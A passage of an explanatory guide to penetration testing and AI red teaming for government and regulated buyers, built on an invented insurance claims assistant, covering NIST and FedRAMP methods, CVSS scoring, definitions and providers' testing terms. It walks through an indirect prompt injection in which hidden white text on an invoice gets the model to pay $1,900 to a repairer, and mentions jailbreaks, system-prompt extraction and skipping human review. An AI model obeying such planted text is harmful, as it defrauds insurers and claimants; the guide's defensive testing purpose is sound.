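# Red-teaming and penetration testing of AI-enabled products for government and regulated buyers

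## Background: the AI-enabled product and the standard penetration test

Penetration testing means attacking a computer system with its owner's permission, for a limited time, and reporting the weaknesses a real attacker could exploit. Government agencies, defence departments, banks, insurers and hospitals commonly want to see the results before they trust a supplier's software with their records. More and more of that software is AI-enabled, meaning that a trained model affects what the product says, decides or does. Buyers of these products have begun to ask for AI red teaming as well, which is adversarial testing of a model or AI-enabled product for security failures, harmful behaviour or both. Penetration testing is the older practice and has settled stages, a familiar report format and a common severity scale.

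### A claims assistant and its layers

The example in this section is an invented product, a claims assistant. A software company, the vendor, builds it on a language model that another company, the model provider, trains and hosts. The assistant reads documents that claimants upload, retrieves their case files and can issue payments of up to $2,000. The vendor sells it to two customers, an insurer and a federal agency that pays disaster-relief claims.

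Suppose a claimant uploads a repair invoice for $640. The application code checks that she is logged in, then stores the file. A retrieval step finds her case file and the wording of her policy. The code combines the vendor's standing instructions, the invoice and the retrieved records into one text and sends it to the model provider's servers. The model returns text containing a summary for the case record and a request, in an agreed format, to pay $640 on case 4417. The code recognises the format, checks the amount against the limit and passes the request to the payment system. A product in which a model chooses and carries out actions like this is an agent.

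| Layer | What it is in the claims assistant | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained language model, which takes in text and produces text | Model provider |
| System prompt | Standing instructions at the head of every request: what the assistant is for, what it must refuse, when to hand a case to a person | Vendor |
| Retrieval | The search step that finds case files and policy wording and adds them to the text for the model | Vendor, working on the customer's records |
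| Tools | Functions that the model can trigger by producing text in the agreed format: look up a case, send a letter, issue a payment | Vendor, with the customer's payment system behind them |
| Application code | The ordinary software around the model: login, file upload, permission checks, the payment limit, logs | Vendor |
| Cloud hosting | Rented servers, storage and networks | A cloud company |

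The penetration test guidance from FedRAMP (2022), the programme through which US agencies approve cloud services, sorts those services into three types, using definitions from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The types differ in how much the customer controls. With "software as a service", the customer uses the provider's running application and controls only a few settings. With "platform as a service", the customer controls its own applications but not the operating system. With "infrastructure as a service", the customer rents processing, storage and networks and controls the operating systems and applications that run on them. The claims assistant is software as a service to the insurer and the agency, and its vendor rents infrastructure from the cloud company.

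This arrangement explains much of the demand for outside evidence. The insurer and the agency are about to entrust medical reports, bank details and the power to make payments to a system whose servers and code they don't control. If it fails, they must answer to the claimants and to whoever supervises them. A bank or hospital that buys hosted software is in much the same position. These buyers have reason to want more than the vendor's assurance that the product is secure, because the vendor has an interest in making the sale.

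*CHECK penetration testing*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), defines a penetration test as "a method for gaining assurance" in a system by trying to breach its security with an adversary's tools and techniques. Under the CHECK scheme, companies that NCSC has vetted test public-sector systems and critical national infrastructure. NCSC's *CHECK Scheme Standard* sets requirements for the testing company, its technical method and how it writes the report. The reporting requirements deserve attention because the report is often the only part of the test that a buyer sees.

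### The four stages of a test

The usual American description of penetration testing is NIST Special Publication 800-115, *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008). It divides a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. FedRAMP's 2022 guidance still lists it among the documents that tests of cloud services must follow.

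During planning, before any attacks begin, the parties identify the rules, management gives written approval, and the team sets its goals. Planning produces the rules of engagement, a signed document that sets out what the testers may attack, how and when they may do so, and when they must stop.

During discovery, testers first collect network addresses, software versions and sometimes staff names, and scan for services that respond to outside connections. They then compare their findings with public databases of known vulnerabilities and with their own experience. Scarfone and colleagues note that searching by hand is much slower than running a scanner but can find new or obscure weaknesses that scanners miss. On the claims assistant, a tester might open two ordinary claimant accounts and notice that the web address of each case page ends in the case number.

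In the attack stage, the tester tries to exploit the possible weaknesses found in discovery. Logged in as the first claimant, she changes the number in the address to the second claimant's and receives the second claimant's medical report. She now has a finding, which is a weakness she has demonstrated and recorded with evidence, a severity and advice on fixing it. The medical report also contains a claims handler's name and login, which she takes back to the discovery stage. Scarfone and colleagues draw the same loop between the two stages, because most penetration tests look for combinations of weaknesses that together give more access than any one alone. A test can also stop before an action that would do damage.

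Testers report throughout the test as well as in a final report. They log the time, tool, command and target of each action, partly so that the organisation can tell their activity from a real intruder's. If they gain administrator rights on a critical system, they immediately tell the contact named in the rules of engagement.

Penetration tests differ in how much the testers know beforehand. In an outsider scenario, as Scarfone and colleagues describe it, the testers receive little more than a range of addresses. In an insider scenario, they start behind the firewall with some access, generally a standard employee's. A later NIST document, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), is a catalogue of safeguards that covers penetration testing in control CA-8. The discussion attached to CA-8 describes a standard method that starts with an analysis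 "based on full knowledge of the system", then lists potential vulnerabilities and tests whether an attacker could exploit them. A blind test is closer to an outside attacker's experience, but the testers use part of a fixed budget to rediscover what the vendor could have told them.

CA-8 requires an organisation to conduct penetration testing, but lets the organisation define how often and on which systems or components. A buyer therefore learns very little from a vendor's statement that it "meets CA-8" without knowing what the vendor chose. On frequency, Scarfone and colleagues suggest that once a year may be enough, given the cost and the risk to live systems, with cheaper scans in between. NIST's optional enhancements to the control include red team exercises and the use of independent testers, who have no real or apparent conflicts of interest over the development, operation or management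 of the system.

### Scans, penetration tests and red team exercises

A vulnerability scan is an automated check for known problems. The scanner identifies the software on each machine and matches it against a database of signatures. This is quick and cheap, but it produces many false alarms and assesses each weakness separately. Several problems that a scanner rates as low-risk can add up to a serious one, and Scarfone and colleagues warn that the low ratings may give an assessor false confidence. A scan of the claims assistant would probably catch an outdated web server but miss the case-number flaw, since no signature specifies which claimant should see which file.

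According to the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit that publishes a list of recommended security controls, vulnerability testing stops once it has established that a known weakness is present, while a penetration tester exploits the weakness to see how far an attacker could get and which data or business process would suffer. CIS also complains that people often use the two names interchangeably, so what a vendor calls a "pen test" may be only the output of a scanner.

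In a cyber red team exercise, the team imitates a particular adversary pursuing a goal, such as getting a fraudulent payment out of the insurer. The exercise also shows whether the defenders notice the attack and how they respond. NIST describes such exercises as extending a penetration test to the organisation's ability to defend itself, under conditions closer to real life than a laboratory. The team often tries to deceive staff by email or telephone.

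Scarfone and colleagues explain the trade-off in their account of covert testing, though they do not use the term "red team". Senior management knows about the test, but the IT staff do not. The testers work slowly to avoid detection, which takes time and money. They do not try to find every vulnerability, and they typically take the easiest way in. The attackers in a red team exercise can therefore succeed completely and still leave most of the product's flaws undiscovered, so a buyer who wants a list of the flaws in the claims assistant should ask for a penetration test instead.

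The boundary between penetration testing and red-teaming is blurred in practice, since a penetration test can also produce findings about detection. The report's contents page is a fair guide to which of the two took place. In the threat-led tests that financial supervisors use, the specification includes a judgement on the defenders. The Bank of England's *STAR-FS Penetration Test Report Specification* (2024) calls for a comment on the firm's detection and response, and on whether they are above or below expectation for a firm of its type.

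### The report and the severity score

FedRAMP's headings give a good idea of what a full report contains: the scope of the target system, the attack vectors (routes of attack) the testers assessed, a timeline, the tests they performed and the results, the findings with evidence, and the access paths (the chains of steps an attacker could take through the system). Because the report includes tests as well as findings, a reader can see what the team tried without success.

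Each finding needs a severity rating. Scarfone and colleagues observed in 2008 that scanners often used their own scales, which made results hard to compare. The usual solution is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10. FIRST, a US-based non-profit for security incident response teams, owns and manages it. *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page of the US government's National Vulnerability Database, lists the ratings for the current versions as low (0.1 to 3.9), medium (4.0 to 6.9), high (7.0 to 8.9) and critical (9.0 to 10.0).

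The case-number flaw shows how the arithmetic works in version 3.1, which is still in use beside version 4.0. An attacker can reach the flaw over the internet (a factor of 0.85), needs no special conditions (0.77), needs only an ordinary account (0.62) and needs no help from a victim (0.85). The formula multiplies these together and then by 8.22:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 2.835

The attacker reads confidential files but alters nothing and takes nothing offline, so the impact subscore is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595. Adding the exploitability subscore gives 6.430. CVSS rounds up to one decimal place, so the final score is 6.5, or medium.

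The flaw rates only medium, even though it opens strangers' medical reports to anyone with an account, because 6.5 is just the Base score. That score covers what NVD calls the innate characteristics of a vulnerability, and other metrics adjust it for the organisation affected. If the insurer records that confidentiality matters more than usual in this system, the impact term rises by half to 5.393 and the same flaw scores 8.3, which is high.

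NVD states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk", and it publishes only Base scores, leaving the other metrics to people who know the setting. It assumes the worst when it lacks information, so a vulnerability published with no details gets a 10.0. *CVSS 4.0 Vulnerability Scoring System* (The Hacker News, 2023) reported that FIRST introduced labels in version 4.0 to show which metrics went into a score. They range from CVSS-B, for Base metrics alone, to CVSS-BTE, for Base, Threat (such as whether attackers are exploiting the flaw) and Environmental metrics together. Version 4.0 also added a supplemental safety metric, which hospitals have more reason than most buyers to check, after criticism that version 3.1 represented health and human safety poorly.

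### Fixing and retesting

Scarfone and colleagues want each scored finding to come with a recommendation that includes its root cause. For the case-number flaw, the quick fix is to add a permission check to one page. But the root cause may be that developers write these checks separately for each page. If so, other pages probably lack them too, and a better fix is a single check that every request must pass.

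The organisation then draws up a plan of action and milestones, which lists each task, the resources it needs and its completion date. Engineers first test each fix on a copy of the system, because it can break something else. The people responsible for configuration approve the fix, the engineers install it, and someone verifies that it works.

Verification can be as simple as a signed statement from the staff who made the change. Scarfone and colleagues accept that this is cheaper in the short term but warn of the risk of never checking the fix technically. In a retest, which is the stronger method, the tester logs in with the same account, requests the same case number, and this time is refused. Scarfone and colleagues add that the test team can verify the fix only if it performs "a mirror copy of the original test".

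### Four assumptions behind the method

That condition makes sense only for a certain kind of software. The cycle of finding, fixing and retesting relies on at least four assumptions, though neither NIST document lists them.

A standard penetration test assumes that the same input gives the same result. When a tester reports that a certain request returned someone else's file, a developer can send the request to reproduce the problem, and the retester can send it again after the repair. If the outcome varied between attempts, a single refusal would prove little. NIST relies on the same assumption when it advises that a test environment's configuration should mirror the live system's as far as practicable, so that the results carry over. Conventional software usually meets this assumption. One exception, the race condition, is on Scarfone and colleagues' list of common flaws. An attack of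 this kind works only if it lands while a program is briefly running with special privileges, so a tester may need many attempts.

Scarfone and colleagues tell testers to look for exploitable defects in design and implementation, and an engineer can locate most of their examples in code or configuration. A buffer overflow comes from a missing check on the length of an input. SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form, comes from a query that includes the user's text without filtering it. Other flaws are wrong settings in a configuration file. A design flaw can be harder to locate, but even a missing permission check belongs at a specific place in the code.

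A patch removes the flaw, so once engineers have corrected the query, that injection stops working for every attacker until somebody changes the code again. A report can therefore mark the finding "closed", and a buyer can make payment or approval depend on closure. Patches sometimes fail or cover only one of several routes to the same weakness, which is a reason to retest. A retest can catch those failures because a successful attack looks different from a failed one.

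A standard penetration test assumes that the vendor controls the whole system. Someone must be able to authorise the attack, provide the system's details and make the repairs, and the method works best when one organisation can do all three. Scarfone and colleagues tell testers to confirm, before they begin, that every public address on their target list belongs to the organisation that hired them. FedRAMP expects the test plan to cover all components, associated services and access paths within the defined boundary. Cloud hosting had already weakened the assumption of full control before language models arrived, since a vendor that rents its servers cannot repair the infrastructure underneath them. It can still change its own code, correct its settings and ask for a retest.

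## What "AI red teaming" means and how it differs from a penetration test

These four assumptions fit the claims assistant poorly because of its model and the text that reaches it. Its login page, permission checks and payment limit are ordinary software and behave as a penetration tester expects.

Suppose a dishonest repairer gives a claimant an invoice for $640 and adds an instruction, in tiny white type, for the assistant to pay $1,900 into the repairer's account. The claimant uploads the invoice, the application code passes all of it to the model, and the model returns a payment request with the new amount and account number. The code checks that $1,900 is under the $2,000 limit and sends the payment. This is prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct if the attacker types it and indirect if, as here, it arrives in a document, web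 page or message.

### How far the four assumptions fail

The same invoice attack may succeed on one upload and fail on the next, because developers commonly build some variation into a model's output. If it works on one upload in five, a retester who uploads the invoice once after an ineffective fix still has an 80% chance of seeing the attack fail. OWASP's *AI security testing*, a guide from a software-security non-profit, recommends running each test several times and reporting how often the attack succeeds.

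Spring and Bawa, in *AI Red Teaming*, written for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), object that ordinary software is unpredictable too. They cite, among other examples, race conditions and a 2021 flaw in the NGINX web server, where changing a byte or so of input could give an attacker total control. Race conditions are a fair precedent for variable output. The NGINX flaw is a weaker one, because it shows sensitivity to small changes in input rather than different results from the same input. Penetration testers also meet race conditions only occasionally, whereas variable output is normal for a language model.

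The second assumption, that an engineer can locate the flaw, holds for only one of the two flaws in the invoice attack. The vendor can log every word that went into the model and still not know why it followed the instructions in the white text. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) lists this opacity among the main differences between AI and traditional software. The other flaw is that the payment tool accepted whatever account number the model supplied, and an engineer can find that in the code.

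The vendor could patch the flaw by blocking white text or the repairer's exact wording, but the next attacker would write the instruction differently. Sinha and colleagues note that many well-known weaknesses in AI systems have no known fix. Researchers have studied adversarial examples, which are inputs such as images altered to fool a classifier, for over a decade with little progress. Conventional security has a few problems like this, including Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors. The usual response is to patch known attacks and add safeguards around the weak component. In the claims assistant, the code could block payments to any account that isn't already on file. That would stop this theft however the attacker words the instruction, though hidden text could still distort the summary that a claims handler reads.

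The vendor has less control than it had with rented servers because it can't retrain the model. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers found a way to make ChatGPT reveal its training data. They notified OpenAI and published their findings 90 days later. OpenAI made the attack less likely to succeed and changed its terms of use to forbid it, but only after they published. According to Sinha and colleagues, Google later released models with the same vulnerability. A vendor building on either company's model could have restricted its own product's data and tools, but only the provider could repair the model.

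### Who defines the term, and how

Several American definitions of AI red teaming come from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order describes it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities" in AI, often under controlled conditions and with the developers' help (Federal Register, 2023). According to the order, dedicated red teams using adversarial methods do most of this work, looking for problems such as harmful or discriminatory outputs, undesirable behaviour, and risks from misuse.

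In the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order*, Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra pointed out that the order's definition of AI red teaming is much broader than the usual security meaning, in which a red team imitates an attacker. It doesn't require an adversarial attack and isn't limited to security. They said it arguably covers penetration tests, automated scans and bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who report flaws), and they warned against conflating these.

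President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but its wording survives in agency documents. The *Glossary of Terms* from NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, repeats both sentences. NIST's glossary entry, *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, includes only the first, which doesn't mention adversarial methods or harmful output, so almost any organised search for faults would qualify. The US defence department's Chief Digital and AI Office calls AI red teaming an "evolving term" for various tests that look for vulnerabilities or bugs.

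CISA's definition is narrower. Spring and Bawa define AI red teaming as "the third-party safety and security evaluation of AI systems" and treat it as a subset of testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), the established framework for checking that software is fit for its purpose. The third-party requirement matters to buyers because a vendor's own staff can meet the 2023 definition but not CISA's.

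Some of the best-known corporate work wouldn't count as AI red teaming under CISA's wording. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft staff report on testing at their own company, which covered safety and security and aimed to emulate real attacks on whole systems. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that Google's red teaming included attempts to steal a model and to plant hidden triggers in it. NVIDIA's included tabletop exercises, which simulate a failure. CSET contrasts these with a public event at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023, where thousands of people signed up to test eight language models. Tasks included getting a model to answer a maths problem wrongly or reveal a fake credit card number. Participants mainly typed prompts, which some experts consider closer to stress testing than to cyber red teaming. A vendor could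 call its product "red-teamed" after any of these exercises.

### Security, harmful output, and bias or accuracy

The definitions differ partly because they combine three objects of testing.

Spring and Bawa quote NIST's definition of security as resistance to intentional, unauthorised acts designed to harm or damage a system. Testers look for stolen files, altered records and unapproved payments.

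Harmful output is content that the product should not produce, such as abuse or instructions for making a weapon. Testers often try to obtain it with a jailbreak, which is input that makes a model produce what its provider or operator has told it to refuse. Harmful output can also appear without an attack. Some of it is also a safety problem, but NIST defines safety in terms of danger to life, health, property or the environment, and much offensive text endangers none of these.

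Bias and accuracy concern how well the product does its ordinary job. The claims assistant might recommend lower payments for one group of claimants or misstate an excess (the part of a loss that the customer bears). OWASP puts functional correctness under "model performance validation", in which testers compare the model's outputs with a set of intended outputs. It treats this as separate from penetration testing and AI security testing. Others are less strict. The White House's Office of Management and Budget, for example, has used "red teaming" for bias tests.

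Security failures and bias need different evidence. A single stolen file proves that a security failure is possible, but a single low payment on a claim is almost no evidence of bias, which a tester can establish only by comparing many similar claims.

CSET observed in 2023 that red teaming's focus on prompts favoured safety over security. The Congressional Research Service sees an apparent shift in federal policy from AI safety under the revoked order to AI security under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026. A federal customer that now requests "AI red teaming" may well mainly mean security, but the vendor should confirm this.

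### Four hard cases

If an insurer's assistant insults a claimant who complains about a delay, the insult is a harmful output under the 2023 definition and presumably a flaw under NIST's. It doesn't fit CISA's definition well, because nobody attacked the system and an insult doesn't endanger life or property. It would score zero on CVSS, the severity scale for ordinary vulnerabilities. Feffer and colleagues call this a "dissentive" risk, meaning that people disagree about what counts and how serious it is. For OWASP, severity depends on the audience and what users know about the system. An insurer might reasonably ignore a rude reply to a tester who spent an hour provoking the assistant, but not the same reply to a family whose house has just burned down.

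In the second case, the assistant wrongly tells a claimant that her policy covers a hotel during repairs. Such errors can be expensive. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) mentions that Air Canada was liable for an incorrect claim by its customer-support chatbot. The 2023 definition covers the error as undesirable behaviour, but CISA's covers it only on a broad reading of danger to property. A penetration tester who didn't know the policy could read the conversation and see nothing wrong. Under OWASP's scheme, an unprovoked error is a matter for performance validation. If a user manipulates the assistant into making the promise, the error becomes a security test result, and the tester has to consider whether the promise is legally binding.

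Disclosure of another customer's file counts under every definition. Feffer and colleagues class leaks of private information as "consentive" risks, which people agree are unacceptable in any context. Deciding who should test for it is harder. If the retrieval step fetched the file without checking the user's permissions, the fault is much like the case-number flaw. OWASP recommends querying the search index directly with different users' credentials. An unauthorised result is a failure even if the model doesn't use it. A team that only types prompts would miss the fault whenever the model left the file out of its answer.

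The repairer's invoice is also a security failure under every definition, but two competent teams could both miss it if one tested only the application code and the other only the model. The first would find that the payment limit works as designed. The second would learn that the model follows instructions in hidden text, but not that the insurer pays out money as a result. Under OWASP's procedure, testers send forged payment requests directly to the tool's access controls, bypassing the model, and also submit hidden instructions through the real upload route. A rule that exists only in the system prompt doesn't count as an enforced control.

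### Is it a branch of cyber red teaming?

The invoice is a good illustration of the argument that Sinha and colleagues make for treating AI red teaming as a "domain-specific evolution" of cyber red teaming. It has five premises:

1. Most AI systems consist of one or more models inside many layers of ordinary software.
2. Attackers take the easiest route and don't care whether it runs through the model or the code.
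3. Red teaming means imitating real attackers, so a team that tests only one part of the system does it badly.
4. Cyber red teams already have what AI red teams tend to lack, including rules of engagement, profiles of likely attackers, procedures for disclosing flaws, and well-maintained tools.
5. Cyber red teaming has already adapted to the internet, cloud services and connected devices, and can adapt to models.

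Researchers who compared 99 papers on AI red teams with 69 on cyber red teams concluded, partly from that comparison, that people from both fields should test AI-enabled systems together. No cyber paper described a team exploiting an AI component, and no AI paper reported a scanning or vulnerability-analysis stage. The comparison covered research papers, so the two fields may overlap more in commercial testing.

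The first two premises clearly hold for the claims assistant. The argument depends mostly on the third, which applies only to failures that involve an attacker, and there was no attacker when the assistant invented the hotel cover. Sinha and colleagues consider the opposing view, that AI and software differ in kind and need separate disclosure centres and bug bounties. They answer that attackers ignore the difference, and that individually secure components can still be vulnerable in combination. This is convincing about security but doesn't help much with harm that occurs in normal use.

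Spring and Bawa have a better answer on that point. They cite the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software flaws led to several deaths in the 1980s with no attacker involved, as proof that software testing has long had to deal with safety. But this example supports placing AI tests within software testing as a whole, which is a much larger category than cyber red teaming.

Gillespie and colleagues at Microsoft Research make the opposing case that a company's technical staff are often poorly placed to decide what counts as harm. Social media companies first relied on their own employees to judge content, and often underestimated the harms that women and minorities faced. Red-team employees may likewise have little training in law, ethics, languages or culture. OpenAI consulted more than 50 outside experts on GPT-4, but they came mainly from cybersecurity and from "trust and safety",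 the field that polices content and abuse on online platforms. Gillespie and colleagues base their argument on their earlier work and the analogy with content moderation, not on an empirical study of red teams, so it doesn't show how often these gaps lead red teams to miss failures.

Still, the concern applies to the claims assistant, because to judge whether a letter misleads a flood victim, the team needs someone who knows insurance law, and perhaps someone who speaks the victim's first language. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) combines the two positions. It describes red teaming as a critical-thinking exercise that goes beyond testing by technical people, and it criticises current practice for being disconnected from established cybersecurity methods.

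The practical disagreement is fairly small, because Sinha and colleagues themselves recommend using psychologists or sociologists for psychological and social harms, and chemists or virologists for weapons risks. For the claims assistant, it would make sense for security testers to lead on files and payments and for claims specialists to judge the answers. Having both groups take part matters more to the insurer than whether their work counts as one discipline or two.

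### Is the term too vague to assure anyone?

Feffer and colleagues, three of whom later co-wrote *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, examined six publicly reported exercises and 104 research papers. They found no consensus on what testers should look for, who they should be, what access they should have or what should happen afterwards. Some crowdsourced testers spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two exercises on company models ran for six or seven months before release. All six exercises found problems, but only three published specific examples of harmful behaviour, and none led to a decision against releasing the model. Feffer and colleagues warn that red teaming could become a way to rubber-stamp models without details of what the testers found and what the developer fixed. They say offering it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater".

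CSET drew a related conclusion for regulators, that a requirement for red teaming is wide open to interpretation without a shared definition. Companies seem to have felt the problem too, since Feffer and colleagues report that even firms with red-teaming experience asked NIST for concrete guidance.

The paper also makes a substantial case for red teaming. In all six exercises, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, so the paper recommends using it alongside other evaluations. Its evidence was limited to what companies had disclosed. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* responds to sceptics with case studies and an explicit threat-modelling scheme, which are useful evidence of method, although the company is describing its own work. Spring and Bawa propose using the existing TEVV framework, which gives red teaming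 a place among other tests but doesn't settle how long a team should spend or what it should attack.

The criticism is right about the label, because "We have red-teamed the assistant" gives the insurer almost no information about what was done. "Pen test" has the same problem, since it can mean only a scanner's output. The criticism is weaker when a test has a stated scope. Feffer and colleagues list questions for defining that scope, covering the version under test, its existing safeguards, the threat, the team's expertise and access, and who is responsible for repairs. A report that covers these points can give real assurance about the failures the team looked for, whatever the vendor calls the test.

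The table compares the two kinds of test as buyers are likely to meet them. Individual engagements can combine the two.

| | Penetration test | AI red teaming |
|---|---|---|
| What it looks for | Exploitable weaknesses in a defined system | Security failures, harmful output or both; some definitions add bias and errors |
| Meaning of the term | Fairly settled | Varies between agencies and companies |
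| Attacker | Always assumed | Assumed for security; harmful output may need none |
| Testers | Security specialists | Security and model specialists, with subject experts for harmful output |
| Repeating an attack | Usually gives the same result | May give a different result, so testers report a rate |
| Cause of a failure | Usually a place in the code or configuration | Often untraceable in the model, traceable in the code around it |
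| Repair | Usually a patch or a changed setting | Limits on what the model can reach or do; sometimes a change by the model provider |
| Likely blind spot | Text that makes the model misuse a permitted function | Ordinary software flaws, if the team only types prompts |

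## Scope, permission and the independence of the tester

The vendor of the claims assistant can authorise an attack on its own login page, but not on the model, which another company owns and runs. Before anyone tries an attack using the repairer's invoice, the vendor has to work out which layers it may attack on its own authority and ask the owners of the rest for permission.

### Drawing the boundary

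A federal agency will define the scope by the authorisation boundary, the set of components that a security approval covers and the assessor must examine. The vendor might draw the boundary around its own code and settings and show the model as an outside service. That would reflect ownership accurately, but the assessment would not fully cover the invoice attack, because the hidden instruction arrives through the vendor's upload page, takes effect in the provider's model and returns to the vendor's code as a payment request. A more useful scope covers the invoice's whole path from upload to payment, including the model, even though nobody at the vendor can look inside it.

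| Layer | What the vendor can test on its own authority | What needs someone else's permission | What the vendor takes on another company's word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application code | Login, file upload, permission checks, payment limit | Tests on a customer's live cases | Little or nothing |
| Tools | Forged payment requests to a dummy payment system | Anything that touches the customer's real payment system | How the customer secures that system |
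| Retrieval | Searches under different users' logins, on invented case files | Searches of the customer's real records | Little, if the vendor runs the search index itself |
| System prompt | Whether the assistant follows its instructions in ordinary use | Attempts to override them, under most providers' terms | How a new version of the model will treat the same instructions |
| Model | Accuracy on sample claims | Jailbreaks and prompt injection, under most providers' terms | Training data, protection of the weights (the numbers that training produced), staff access to stored prompts |
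| Cloud hosting | The vendor's own servers and settings | Attacks on the cloud company's own services | Physical security, separation between customers |

The vendor can learn a good deal without the provider's permission by testing as if an attacker already controlled the model's output. When testers send forged payment requests straight to the payment tool, as OWASP recommends, no prompt reaches the provider, so the provider's rules on jailbreaks don't apply. These tests can show whether the code blocks payments to accounts that aren't on file, and whether an attacker can change the account on file. Only a test that includes the model can show how often hidden text causes the model to make such requests.

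A vendor cannot open some of its AI provider's systems to testing. OpenAI, for instance, states in its published security measures that its services undergo penetration testing at least once a year. The vendor learns from this how often the tests happen, but not what the testers attacked. A buyer who wants more needs contract terms that bind the provider. Flow-down rules, such as those of the US General Services Administration, serve this purpose by requiring a main contractor to pass certain duties on to its subcontractors.

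### What the providers permit

Cloud providers readily permit ordinary penetration testing. Microsoft stopped requiring advance approval for tests on Azure, its cloud, in June 2017. Google Cloud customers don't need to notify Google if their tests affect only their own projects, according to Google's *Cloud Security FAQ*. AWS, Amazon's cloud company, lets customers test their own infrastructure on a list of services without approval, according to its *Vulnerability Reporting* page. They may not test AWS's own services, according to an answer on AWS re:Post, the company's support forum. A firm hired to test what a vendor runs on Azure needs the vendor's explicit written authorisation, which Microsoft won't give on the vendor's behalf.

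The terms for models are much stricter. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits bypassing the safeguards on the company's Claude models, for example by jailbreaking or prompt injection, without its prior authorisation. This binds customers who reach Claude through a cloud company, and also the end users of products built on it. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version that takes effect on November 20, 2026, prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" and circumventing the company's safeguards. AWS (2025) forbids customers to intentionally circumvent safety filters on its own models or on other companies' models on its platform. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has a similar ban, but Google may make exceptions, including for scientific purposes. ConductAtlas' *Acceptable Use and Prohibited Conduct*, a record of Google's general terms of service, quotes a ban on jailbreaking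 and prompt injection outside Google's own testing programmes. A business customer's cloud contract may differ.

In its rules of engagement for security testing, Microsoft encourages customers to try to bypass system prompt restrictions, provided they work within their own tenant (their own area of the cloud) and report any vulnerabilities. Customers may not extract model weights or training data, or exploit a weakness further once they have proved it exists.

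It isn't clear whether the stricter terms cover the repairer's invoice. Anthropic mentions prompt injection as a way of making a model produce harmful output, but a request to pay $1,900 looks harmless unless someone checks the account number. "Unsolicited" is unclear too, because the vendor asked for the test but OpenAI didn't. AWS advises customers to red-team their agents regularly, including for prompt injection. It presumably wants them to attack only their own agents and not the model's safety filters, but a single hidden instruction can attack both. The vendor would be unwise to rely on its own reading of any of these terms when it can ask for written permission.

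Anthropic may limit, suspend or end a customer's access if it suspects a violation, and OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 holds the customer responsible for everything that happens under its account. If the testers share an account with the live product, a suspension would stop the assistant for every claimant. The testers should use a separate account that the provider knows about.

Testing may require permission from more than one company. AWS explains that on Bedrock, its service for renting models from several companies, each model provider keeps its own acceptable-use policy and AWS applies its own abuse detection. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* adds that some models come with a separate licence from the seller. Likewise, a vendor that reaches Claude through Microsoft's cloud can't treat Microsoft's encouragement as authorisation from Anthropic.

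OpenAI limits its exceptions to the approved partner, use and conditions, so a permission letter addressed to the vendor may not protect the testing firm it hires. The letter should name the testers, the account, the model version, the dates and the kinds of attack. If the provider refuses permission, the report's scope section should record the refusal. Otherwise the insurer may assume the testers attacked the model and found nothing.

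Testing firms may also hold an approval that could be mistaken for this permission. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), approved security teams are blocked less often when they use Claude to test other systems. The usage policy still applies to them in full, so the approval doesn't entitle a firm to jailbreak Claude. The basic approval also excludes client work, for which a firm must apply separately.

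Providers' terms can also add to the scope. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review a model's recommendation on an insurance claim before anyone acts on it, unless the decision is wholly favourable to the claimant. The assistant could therefore pay a $640 claim in full without review, where the law allows it, but a qualified person would have to review a decision to pay only $400. OpenAI prohibits automating high-stakes insurance decisions without human review and lists no exception for favourable ones. Under either provider's terms, testers should check whether text in an uploaded document can make the assistant skip this review.

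### What each level of access can show

The rules of engagement also fix how much the tester can see.

| Access | What the tester has | What a successful attack shows | What a failed attack leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside user | The public pages, without an account | Anyone on the internet could do it | Almost everything behind the login |
| Authenticated user | A claimant's account and the upload page | Any claimant could do it | Which layer stopped the attack, and whether other wording would work |
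| System prompt and logs | The standing instructions, the text that reached the model, its reply and the code's decision | Which layers failed | Whether the model would resist a better attack |
| Model weights | A private copy of the model | The model has a weakness, which the product around it may or may not contain | Flaws in the application code, retrieval and tools |

Suppose the tester uploads the invoice with its hidden instruction, and the assistant pays the correct $640 to the correct account. To a tester with only a claimant's account, this looks like a successful defence, but the logs may show otherwise. The software that extracts text from the file may have dropped the white text, so the model never received the instruction and the test doesn't show whether it would have followed it. The model may have requested $1,900 and the code blocked it, in which case the insurer is relying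 entirely on the code. Or the model may have read the instruction and ignored it, which is a better result, but from only one upload.

A tester who has the model's weights can calculate which changes to an attack make the wanted reply more likely, instead of guessing, and can repeat the attack as often as her own computers allow. If she still fails, that is stronger evidence that the model resists the attack than failure through the upload page, though not proof. Few vendors can offer this access because providers of hosted models don't share the weights, but a vendor that runs a model with published weights on its own servers can.

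NIST's standard method starts from full knowledge of the system, which is sensible here too. The vendor can give the tester the system prompt and logs, then ask her to repeat each successful attack from an ordinary claimant's account. If an attack works only for someone who has read the system prompt, it should probably be rated less severe. The vendor should still fix it, because attackers sometimes extract system prompts.

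### Rules of engagement for a product that acts

An AI-enabled product that can spend money and write to people needs several additions to the ordinary rules of engagement.

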